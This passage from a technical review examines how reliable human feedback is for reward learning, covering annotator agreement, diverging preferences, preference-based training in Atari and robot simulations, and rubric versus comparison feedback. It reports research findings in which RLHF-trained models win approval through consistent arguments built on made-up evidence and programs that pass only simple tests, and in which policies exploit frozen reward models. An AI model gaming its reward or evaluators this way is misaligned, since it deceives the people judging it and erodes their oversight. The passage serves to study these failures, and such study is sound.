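kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

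If people picked each text half the time, a kappa of 0.170 means they agreed on 58.5% of pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 71% under the earlier assumptions. The paper justifies replacing people with GPT-4 by citing its similar agreement with them (0.219), but matching evaluators who barely agree with each other is weak evidence of accuracy.

Evaluators' lack of knowledge is harder to notice when they rely on the same visible cue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length as a cue that can make an answer look more helpful. If two people who cannot follow either of two medical explanations both choose the longer one, their labels will match.

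### When evaluators use different criteria

Evaluators can also agree with each other but use a different criterion from the developer's. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project in which labelers preferred summaries that copied passages from the source. The resulting model wrote summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, practice items with immediate feedback, and a chat room for discussing difficult cases.

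In other cases there is no single criterion to teach. If 84% of people sincerely prefer one answer and 16% the other, two people picked at random agree 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if everyone wanted the same thing but made mistakes 16% of the time, so we can't tell from an agreement rate whether people have different preferences or are making mistakes.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five people scoring each response from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

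They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, which could overlap:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They based this on their own reading of a small number of examples, and they agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). But the result is plausible for open-ended requests. When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reader may want a 53-word answer and another a 356-word answer.

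Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when training included every annotator's label. They proposed a model that predicts a mean and a spread of rewards for each response. Suppose two responses have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split in both cases.

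On MultiPref, the new model predicted which response people preferred as well as a standard one did (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at telling pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.615 against 0.458 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Its detection is still weak, so developers who need to know whether people disagree about an item should collect several labels for it.

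*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts both mean and spread, and uses four datasets with several labels per comparison. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can end up selecting one acceptable answer and discarding the others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no preference, because people asked to choose will do so even when they have no view. Showing the same pair to the same person on another day, with the order reversed, would expose some of these labels.

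*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%, the point at which a two-way choice carries no information. Such estimates assume that there is a right answer, so they may count sincere minority views as errors.

Written criteria can help annotators agree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave annotators an explicit criterion for each item and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, it had removed 23% of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators could not reach a consensus, so this figure overstates how well people would agree on new items.

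Narrow questions can also make agreement look better than it is. In *SoliReward* (2025), kappa fell below 0.1 in one trial where people rated generated videos on a multi-level scale, while people using yes-or-no checklists agreed about 89% of the time. If 90% of the correct answers were "yes", two people who each picked "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of answers, and 89% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.39.

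### When training shapes the output to win approval

Evaluators who judge a model well before training may judge it badly afterwards, because training rewards the model for whatever they approve of. Wen and colleagues tested this by applying RLHF to small language models, with about 7 billion parameters. People evaluated answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced each answer.

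Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the passages, one trained on judgements by people with no time limit and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated the students' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements.

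Human approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

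The last column covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On these questions, evaluators in the first experiment ended up right only 41.5% of the time. At that accuracy, a majority vote of three evaluators with independent errors would be right only 37% of the time, so voting would make the labels worse.

Evaluators' comments help explain the change. The original model's arguments often began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them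 and was easier to recognize as wrong.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people do not explain it either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

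The models are old and small by current standards, and people judged them under tight time limits, so the exact rates may not carry over. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%. On a set of marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

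Approval and agreement rates can both rise while accuracy falls, so they don't reveal this failure. The direct way to find it is to compare labels with correct answers before and after training.

### Running a pilot

A pilot of a few hundred items can test these conditions before the main purchase of labels:

1. **Settle the answers.** Experts judge about 200 items separately, with the full record and no time limit, and then discuss their differences. Discussion raised agreement among Stiennon and colleagues to about 95%, from 65–80% without it. Items that still divide the experts go into a separate set for studying differences in taste.
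2. **Screen the evaluators.** *HREF* (2024) required candidates to judge at least 9 of 10 easy pairs correctly and hired 16 of the 50 people who took the test. Someone guessing would pass about 1% of the time, someone with 80% accuracy 38%, and someone with 95% accuracy 91%.
3. **Copy the real working conditions.** Five evaluators label each item independently, using the planned interface, instructions and time limit.
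4. **Change one condition at a time.** Other evaluators of similar skill label the same items with more time, the full record or a clearer criterion. A rise in accuracy identifies the condition that was failing.

The screening test catches inattention but reveals little about how people will handle hard items. Even after screening, agreement in *HREF* averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of request.

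Comparing evaluators' answers with expert answers shows whether collecting more labels per item will help. If individuals are right 84% of the time and a majority of five is right about 97% of the time, their errors are close to independent and extra labels will help. If the majority is right only 86% of the time, the evaluators share a bias or some items are too hard for most of them. More votes will not fix those errors, so the developer should examine the items the majority got wrong.

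With 200 items and an accuracy of 84%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, and halving it takes four times as many items. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate more accurately from small samples how well a language model's scores match human ones. They drew 20 random subsets and chose the one on which several models agreed with each other about as much as on the full set. This reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a single random sample. A pilot could choose items for the experts in the same way, although Unell and colleagues did not test that use.

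Some pilot items should contain mistakes that the policy made on its own, because errors that a developer plants may be easier to find than errors that remain after training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had scored 99.3% at identifying deliberately planted faults. It did little better than guessing on the mistakes of their RLHF-trained models.

The pilot also needs repeating as the policy changes, with fresh outputs and new expert answers. Evaluators' standards can change too. Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeler 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, and most batches repeated a comparison between the same early model's summaries and human-written ones. Labelers preferred one to the other at a roughly constant rate, so this check gave no sign that their standards were drifting.

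## What games and simulated robots show about uneven feedback

Video games and physics simulators compute the true reward for free, so researchers can hide it from the policy, train on human labels instead, and then use the hidden reward to measure how well the labels worked. Few other tasks allow such a direct check. To find out whether people judge legal memos well, for example, a developer has to pay experts for the right answers. How well human labels work varies widely, even between games that look equally simple.

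### Hiding the true reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compared three sources of reward on the same tasks:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the policy the true reward at every step.
- Synthetic labels came from a program that added up the true reward in each clip and preferred the clip with the higher total.
- Human labels came mostly from contractors, who watched the clips without seeing a score.

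Synthetic labels contain no mistakes, so the performance gap between training on them and ordinary training shows how much learning from a limited number of comparisons hurts performance. Comparing the results from synthetic and human labels shows the effect of having people do the labeling.

Atari games display the score on screen, so the researchers also had to black it out to stop the policy from finding the reward there. They did the same with the count of enemy ships in Beamrider and the speedometer in Enduro.

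Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. Their instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the policy had got into its situation, so a policy with more lives left, for example, earned no credit for them.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

On eight simulated robot tasks, a policy trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human labels were as useful as about 350 synthetic ones.

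With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policy did slightly better than with the true reward. This is odd, because the synthetic labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. The researchers suggest that the reward model rewards any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy gets useful feedback earlier. Changes in the scale of the rewards may also have contributed.

Human labels clearly outperformed synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less. The contractors and the program that produced the synthetic labels were therefore applying different criteria, and the better one came from the researchers' instructions.

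The Atari experiments used 5,500 human labels per game on seven games. On most of them, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. The researchers list three possible reasons: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and uneven work rates bunched the labels in narrow parts of the game. Uneven work rates are a scheduling problem, so part of the gap may be unrelated to how well people judge.

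The results were most extreme in Qbert and Enduro. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. With synthetic labels, the policy eventually came close to the performance of ordinary training, but with human labels it never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspect this is because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

In the racing game Enduro, players score by overtaking other cars. A random policy rarely overtakes any, so the true reward and the synthetic labels both gave it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the true reward.

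The learning algorithm also affects which games look difficult, so a low score doesn't prove that the feedback was poor. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the preference training with a different algorithm. The new policy scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the earlier one had scored 0, but only 5,800 in Qbert, where the earlier one had reached 13,000.

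The evidence for the human results is also thin, since each comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers supplied the human labels for two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. "Half as efficient" is a rough estimate, and another run could change the result for an individual game.

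### Behaviours with no reward function

The same method also trained behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 labels collected in less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It rewarded backward rotation, with bonuses for features such as height, and produced a much less elegant flip.

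A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 labels. With about 1,300 labels, a policy learned to drive level with other cars in Enduro, although the game's score rewards passing them. It stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted its driving.

These are favourable cases for human feedback. The researchers gave the labels themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted and how the system would use their answers. There was no hidden score to check the results against, so the only evidence is the videos and the researchers' own judgement.

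### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, a procedure called ablation.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and volleys went on indefinitely. The standard method instead collected 500 Atari labels at the start and the rest during training, at a falling rate. It trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, which gave new behaviour more weight.

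**Comparisons or scores.** In another test, a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a number carries more information than a choice, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the model struggled to predict them. On Atari, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. The test did not measure human consistency, since the program never made a mistake. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

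**Clip length.** On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much more per label from clips than from single frames, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length in that proportional range. However, all the Atari games used clips of 25 timesteps, and Qbert may have needed longer ones.

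To choose which clips to show people, the standard method trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. Software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers call disagreement a crude approximation to the expected value of the information in each answer, which they would have preferred to use. Models can disagree about a pair because it is strange or nearly tied, and the answer may then do little to improve them.

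Later studies have had similar trouble with choosing by disagreement. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a newer method with synthetic labels on 12 tasks. Choosing by disagreement did far worse than random choice on two of them, a robot hand holding a pen and a large maze, and those two results were enough to make the overall result look unfavourable.

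### Which games gave a faithful reward model

Ibarz and colleagues trained policies on nine Atari games, including three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Each policy first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. Without the recordings, the policies made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Evaluators cannot make useful comparisons if a policy never reaches anything worth rewarding.

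To check a reward model, they added up its predictions over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted the totals against the true score. A perfect substitute would put every point on a straight line. Synthetic labels came reasonably close in most games, especially over the longer stretches. Human labels gave more mixed results:

| Game | Match between human-trained reward model and score | Reason or detail |
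|---|---|---|
| Enduro | Good, especially over long stretches | Synthetic labels also gave a good match |
| Qbert, Hero | Coarse over 25 steps, good over 1,000 | In Qbert, labels did not separate covering one tile from covering two |
| Breakout, Pong | Poor | Evaluators cared more about hitting the ball than scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Poor | Evaluators punished deaths, which the score ignores, and the game is very sensitive to wrong labels |

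Ibarz and colleagues report no such failure in the other three games, Beamrider, Private Eye and Seaquest. The match in Qbert suggests that the 2017 failure was not inevitable, because labels that miss small differences can still add up to a good reward over a long stretch.

A reward model's fit to its labels can be a misleading measure of its quality. In Enduro, the model's error on the synthetic labels was more than four times the lowest possible value, the worst result among the nine games. The game awards points continuously, so the program that produced the labels often rated one of two nearly identical clips as better because it had earned a single extra point. The reward model missed these differences but learned the important events, such as crashes, and the policy learned to play well.

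Even when every comparison is correct, a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it is compared with a clip worth 11 points or one worth 100. The model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to link the values in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, the labels did not show how many more points come from collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than from shooting enemies. The policy trained on these labels never learned to surface and scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a policy trained on the true reward. But the true reward was available at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of the first policy's experience.

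Human labels produced a better policy than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and similar in most other games. Contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge.

A game with rare rewards is very sensitive to labeling mistakes because few pairs of clips differ in score. As a rough example, suppose 5% of 6,800 pairs differ, giving 340 informative labels. If people mistakenly prefer one clip over the other in 5% of the 6,460 tied pairs, they add 323 false preferences, almost as many as the informative labels.

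The program labelled new clips every 100,000 steps, while people labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. The longer wait for human labels may explain some of the shortfall.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and used it to train a new policy from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training, because the reward model had already learned from the full set of labels. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, a clear case of over-optimization.

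The early-label test in Pong had a simpler explanation, since that reward model had never seen good play. The frozen models had learned from clips of successful policies, but a new policy can reach situations that the old ones never visited, where the reward model makes errors. Even a reward model that is accurate over 1,000 steps may give its reward slightly too early or too late, and in some games a policy can exploit this.

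When labelling continues during training, the exploit soon appears in the clips and evaluators mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although the score sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training, especially when labels contained mistakes. This remedy depends on evaluators recognizing the exploit, so it would not have caught the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

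A study with simulated feedback gives some further support. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on sets of 10,000 error-free feedback items and kept the models fixed afterward. On Swimmer and Ant, the resulting policies did significantly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The 2017 experiments had nearly matched training on the true reward for both robots, using 700 human labels collected as the policy learned. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the learning algorithm, so the timing of the labels is only one possible explanation.

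### When people reward progress

Reward shaping means giving extra reward for progress towards a goal, and people often do it without being asked. It explains the success in Enduro and probably in Beamrider, but it also caused some of the worst failures.

In Pong and Breakout, evaluators rewarded hitting the ball. The policy then learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, punishing deaths produced a passive policy, since a character that does little is less likely to die. Evaluators also preferred clips where the policy seemed to explore in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to help in games that are hard to explore, but it created what they call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

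The difference seems to be whether a policy can keep collecting the partial reward without finishing the task. Getting closer to a car in Enduro usually leads to passing it, but in a ball game a policy can keep hitting the ball forever without winning a point.

Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but this did not prevent shaping. The 2017 instructions for Breakout may even have encouraged it, because they began with hitting the ball and mentioned breaking blocks only afterwards. On Ant, by contrast, the researchers chose the intermediate goal themselves, and standing upright is hard to exploit because a robot that stands still loses the tiebreaker to one that walks.

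### Recent tests with human evaluators

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One person viewed 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and labelled 1,000 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person had designed the reward function used to generate synthetic labels, but their choices matched that function on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties (a kappa of about 0.21).

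Merk and colleagues conclude that the function failed to capture qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but other causes probably contributed to the disagreement between the evaluator and the function. Software chose some of the pairs because the reward models disagreed about them, so many may have been close calls. The function also penalized rapid changes in the drone's control commands, which are as hard to see in a video as a robot's joint torques. Because the study had only one evaluator, it can't show how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent labelling.

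The human labels were still good enough to train a policy that flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone. Policies trained on the hand-written function and on synthetic labels also flew them. Merk and colleagues then used human labels alone to teach the drone a vertical figure-eight, for which they wrote no reward function.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared synthetic and human labels on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. Policies averaged 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones. Human labels did slightly better on Hopper (109.3 against 105.7), but on one of two datasets for a walking robot, the score fell from 108.1 with synthetic labels to 90.8 with human ones. Two other tasks have identical synthetic results, including the margin of error, which suggests a copying mistake. Without those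 two tasks, the averages are 87.1 for synthetic labels and 83.1 for human ones.

The close match on Hopper may be partly due to the instructions. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) observes that the criteria given to labellers in such datasets closely follow the simulator's reward function. For Hopper, both favour speed and stability. Labellers were in effect applying the researchers' formula by eye, so their agreement with it is weak evidence of what they would have preferred without instructions.

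In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a much worse match for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen, with human labels contradicting the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. They describe this as noise, but random guessing would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. Chance can push a small sample higher, and would produce at least 60 contradictions in 100 labels about 3% of the time. If chance is not the explanation, the labellers were probably judging something that the reward function does not measure. A policy trained on their labels would then get a low score even if it did what they wanted.

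### How far synthetic labels misrepresent people

Researchers often imitate human error by changing some of the synthetic labels at random. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) changes 16% or 28% of them, well above the 5–10% error rate that Ibarz and colleagues observed. Such tests can therefore be harder than real labelling in terms of random mistakes.

Randomly changing simulated labels does not reproduce the other differences between simulated and human feedback. For example, an evaluator who values every hit in Pong gives the same "wrong" answer each time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* adds that labels from a crowd may mix several sets of preferences, which methods built for one annotator can struggle to fit. Simulated labellers also tend to answer immediately and without limit. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which provides a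 platform and datasets for human feedback, criticizes experiments that assume a perfect expert who can give infinite feedback.

Synthetic labels are a reasonable guide to how well human labels will work when the instructions match the reward function and the clip shows everything that matters. The 2017 robot results suggest that a human label might then be anywhere from half as useful as a synthetic one to equally useful. When people use a different criterion, no fixed ratio applies, because their labels can work better than synthetic ones, as on Ant, or train the policy towards a different goal, as in Pong.

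Synthetic labels also require a reward function, which most tasks that need human feedback lack. Experiments with synthetic labels can show which learning algorithm makes better use of correct answers, but testing whether people can give those answers requires real evaluators.

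## Choosing what to ask evaluators

Real evaluators can compare two outputs, score one, check it against a rubric, do the task themselves or write down what is wrong. A rubric is a list of criteria, written in advance, against which someone scores an output. These forms of feedback differ in what they demand of the evaluator and in what a reward model can learn from them:

| Form | What the evaluator must know | What takes the time | What the reward model learns |
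|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two outputs is better | Reading both | Their order |
| Numerical score | Where the output falls on a fixed scale | Reading one and placing it | A number for that output |
| Rubric | Whether the output meets each criterion | Reading one and checking every criterion, after an expert has written the list | Which requirements the output meets |
| Demonstration | How to do the task well | Doing the task | That this behaviour beats the alternatives |
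| Written criticism | What is wrong, and why | Reading one and explaining | Whatever survives when someone turns the words into numbers |

Evaluators can compare two behaviors without a scale, which is the main reason "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) uses comparisons instead of scores. Demonstrations require the most skill, since a person who can judge a backflip usually cannot perform one.

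With a rubric, an expert decides what matters in an answer and someone else can check for it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends wording each criterion so that the checker doesn't need the expert's training. A doctor who writes a rubric then doesn't have to read every answer.

Metz and colleagues describe how a reward model can learn from several of these forms. For scores, training reduces the squared difference between the evaluator's number and the total reward the model predicts. A demonstration becomes a comparison in which the expert's behaviour ranks above random behaviour, and a correction becomes one in which the improved version ranks above the original. There is no standard way to turn written criticism into a training signal. The comment "Too close to the edge", for example, could become a correction, a new rubric criterion or a low score for all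 situations near an edge.

In their simulations, evaluators' feedback was a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions. Across ten robot and driving tasks, these scores generally produced the best policies and still worked well when the researchers added errors. But a program calculated them by averaging the true reward over each group, which people would find very hard to do. The result suggests that feedback about whole classes of behaviour would be valuable if people could give it accurately.

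### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

Researchers have rarely asked the same experts for both comparisons and rubric scores. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected both from 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to write counterarguments to a brief, and another is to write a checklist for closing a share purchase.

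Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs at three levels of quality. Its prompts called for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The intended order then served as the right answer, so that neither method under test defined what quality meant. Lawyers alternated between methods. On one task they scored three outputs, one from each level, using a rubric that legal experts had written. On the next they compared the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

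| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Rate at which single judgements matched the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons did better than rubric scores on both measures, by 0.758 on one but only 0.127 on the other. The second measure is how often an individual lawyer put two outputs in the intended order. A tied rubric score counts as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

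The rank correlation measures the lawyers as a group, pooling all their judgements on a task into a single order of the three levels. A perfect order scores 1, an order with two neighbouring levels swapped scores 0.5, a complete reversal scores −1, and guessing averages 0. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. This is why the pooled order was nearly perfect even though individual judgements were only modestly accurate.

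Pooling did little to improve the rubric scores. The averages put any two levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of tasks, about as often as a single lawyer's scores did. Yang and colleagues explain that averaging more scores gives a more precise estimate of the order the rubric produces, which may differ from the intended one. The rubrics also separated the levels poorly, with two outputs from different levels earning the same points on a criterion in about three-quarters of cases. This can happen when a memo mentions every required clause but analyses them badly.

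Length accounts for much of the lawyers' success with comparisons. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, the model rewrote the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. They had originally chosen the excellent output 70.3% of the time, but now chose it only 43.7% of the time. The researchers assumed that length helps the excellent output when it is longer as much as it hurts when it is shorter:

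0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. With outputs of equal length, the lawyers would choose the excellent one 57.0% of the time, which is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. However, the follow-up covered only some of the pairs and did not repeat the rubric scoring. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer memo can contain more useful analysis.

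The lawyers may have been quick for the same reason. In about half the pairs, one output was at least 596 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, reading just the extra words would take more than two minutes, which is longer than the median comparison took. Lawyers saw each output in two comparisons, so they could read faster the second time, but many probably skimmed.

The intended order is also questionable, because all three levels came from prompting a single model. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real memo might be thorough but unclear. They may also have changed the style in ways a lawyer could notice without thinking about the law. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic. But lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched the intended order in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with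 four to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may have paid less attention or disagreed about what makes a memo better.

### Training on rubrics

Other studies found that rubrics work well as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, usually from a reference answer. A model judge, which labels outputs in place of a person, then checked the policy's answers against the rubric. As in the checklist method of Dash and colleagues, the reward in the simplest version is the fraction of criteria met, but important criteria carry more weight.

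One rubric concerns a patient who needs sodium bicarbonate for severe acidosis. It has two essential criteria (weighted 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that misses only the essential criterion of recommending a safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends a safe dose but misses two important criteria scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74, so it gets a lower reward even though it is less dangerous.

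Policies did better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this version with other rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that comes with rubrics written by doctors:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Model judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Model judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
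| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points without any rubric, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2, so a large share of the improvement came from the answer itself. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favors policies trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method beat the judge's unaided mark by only 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

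Gunjal and colleagues did not test rubrics against a reward model trained on human comparisons, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did. It used either checklists or existing reward models to decide which of two responses a policy should learn from. The policies trained with checklists were better at following instructions. Checklists suit this task because an instruction often states its own criteria, such as a word limit or a required topic.

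Rubrics can also be combined with a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues, who used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Another group covered by the survey wrote rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in maths, which checking only the final answer would miss.

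These results are compatible with the legal study because Yang and colleagues measured how well people could rank finished outputs, while the training studies measured how much a policy improved. A rubric may work well for distinguishing an answer that includes the safe dose from one that omits it, but poorly for distinguishing two memos that both cover the required points. If so, rubrics would help most early in training, when answers still have obvious gaps, and comparisons would help more once the policy meets most of the criteria.

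The strength of the alternatives also matters. The medical rubrics beat scores from a model judge, and the checklists beat general-purpose reward models, but neither was tested against expert comparisons on the same tasks. Medical questions also tend to have clearer reference answers than questions of legal strategy.

A direct test would be to train one reward model on the lawyers' comparisons and another on their rubric scores, then use each to train a policy for new legal tasks. Other lawyers could judge the policies' outputs, with length controlled, using criteria that were not used to train either reward model. The JudgmentBench data could be used to train the two reward models, but Yang and colleagues did not attempt this.

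A developer can use both forms without waiting for that test. If a memo must cite the governing statute, evaluators can use a rubric to identify and reject memos that don't, then rank the rest by comparing them. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which lawyers read the rubric as a guide before making comparisons.

### Ambiguity that more labels cannot resolve

Whichever form of feedback a developer chooses, the labels only cover situations that come up. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly different forms narrow down the possible reward functions. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken and lava cells entered. Every correct answer rules out some of the possible weights.

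With only five answers in a small grid, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate reward functions. A single demonstration implies that the expert's route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, while a comparison covers only one pair. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more because they can rank any two routes, including bad ones and ones with different starting points. Demonstrations show only the best route, so they never reveal which of two bad routes is worse.

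But even unlimited comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous. In these two grids, a robot has to get from S to G, and L is lava:

```
Grid 1        Grid 2
S . G         S L G
. . .         . . .
```

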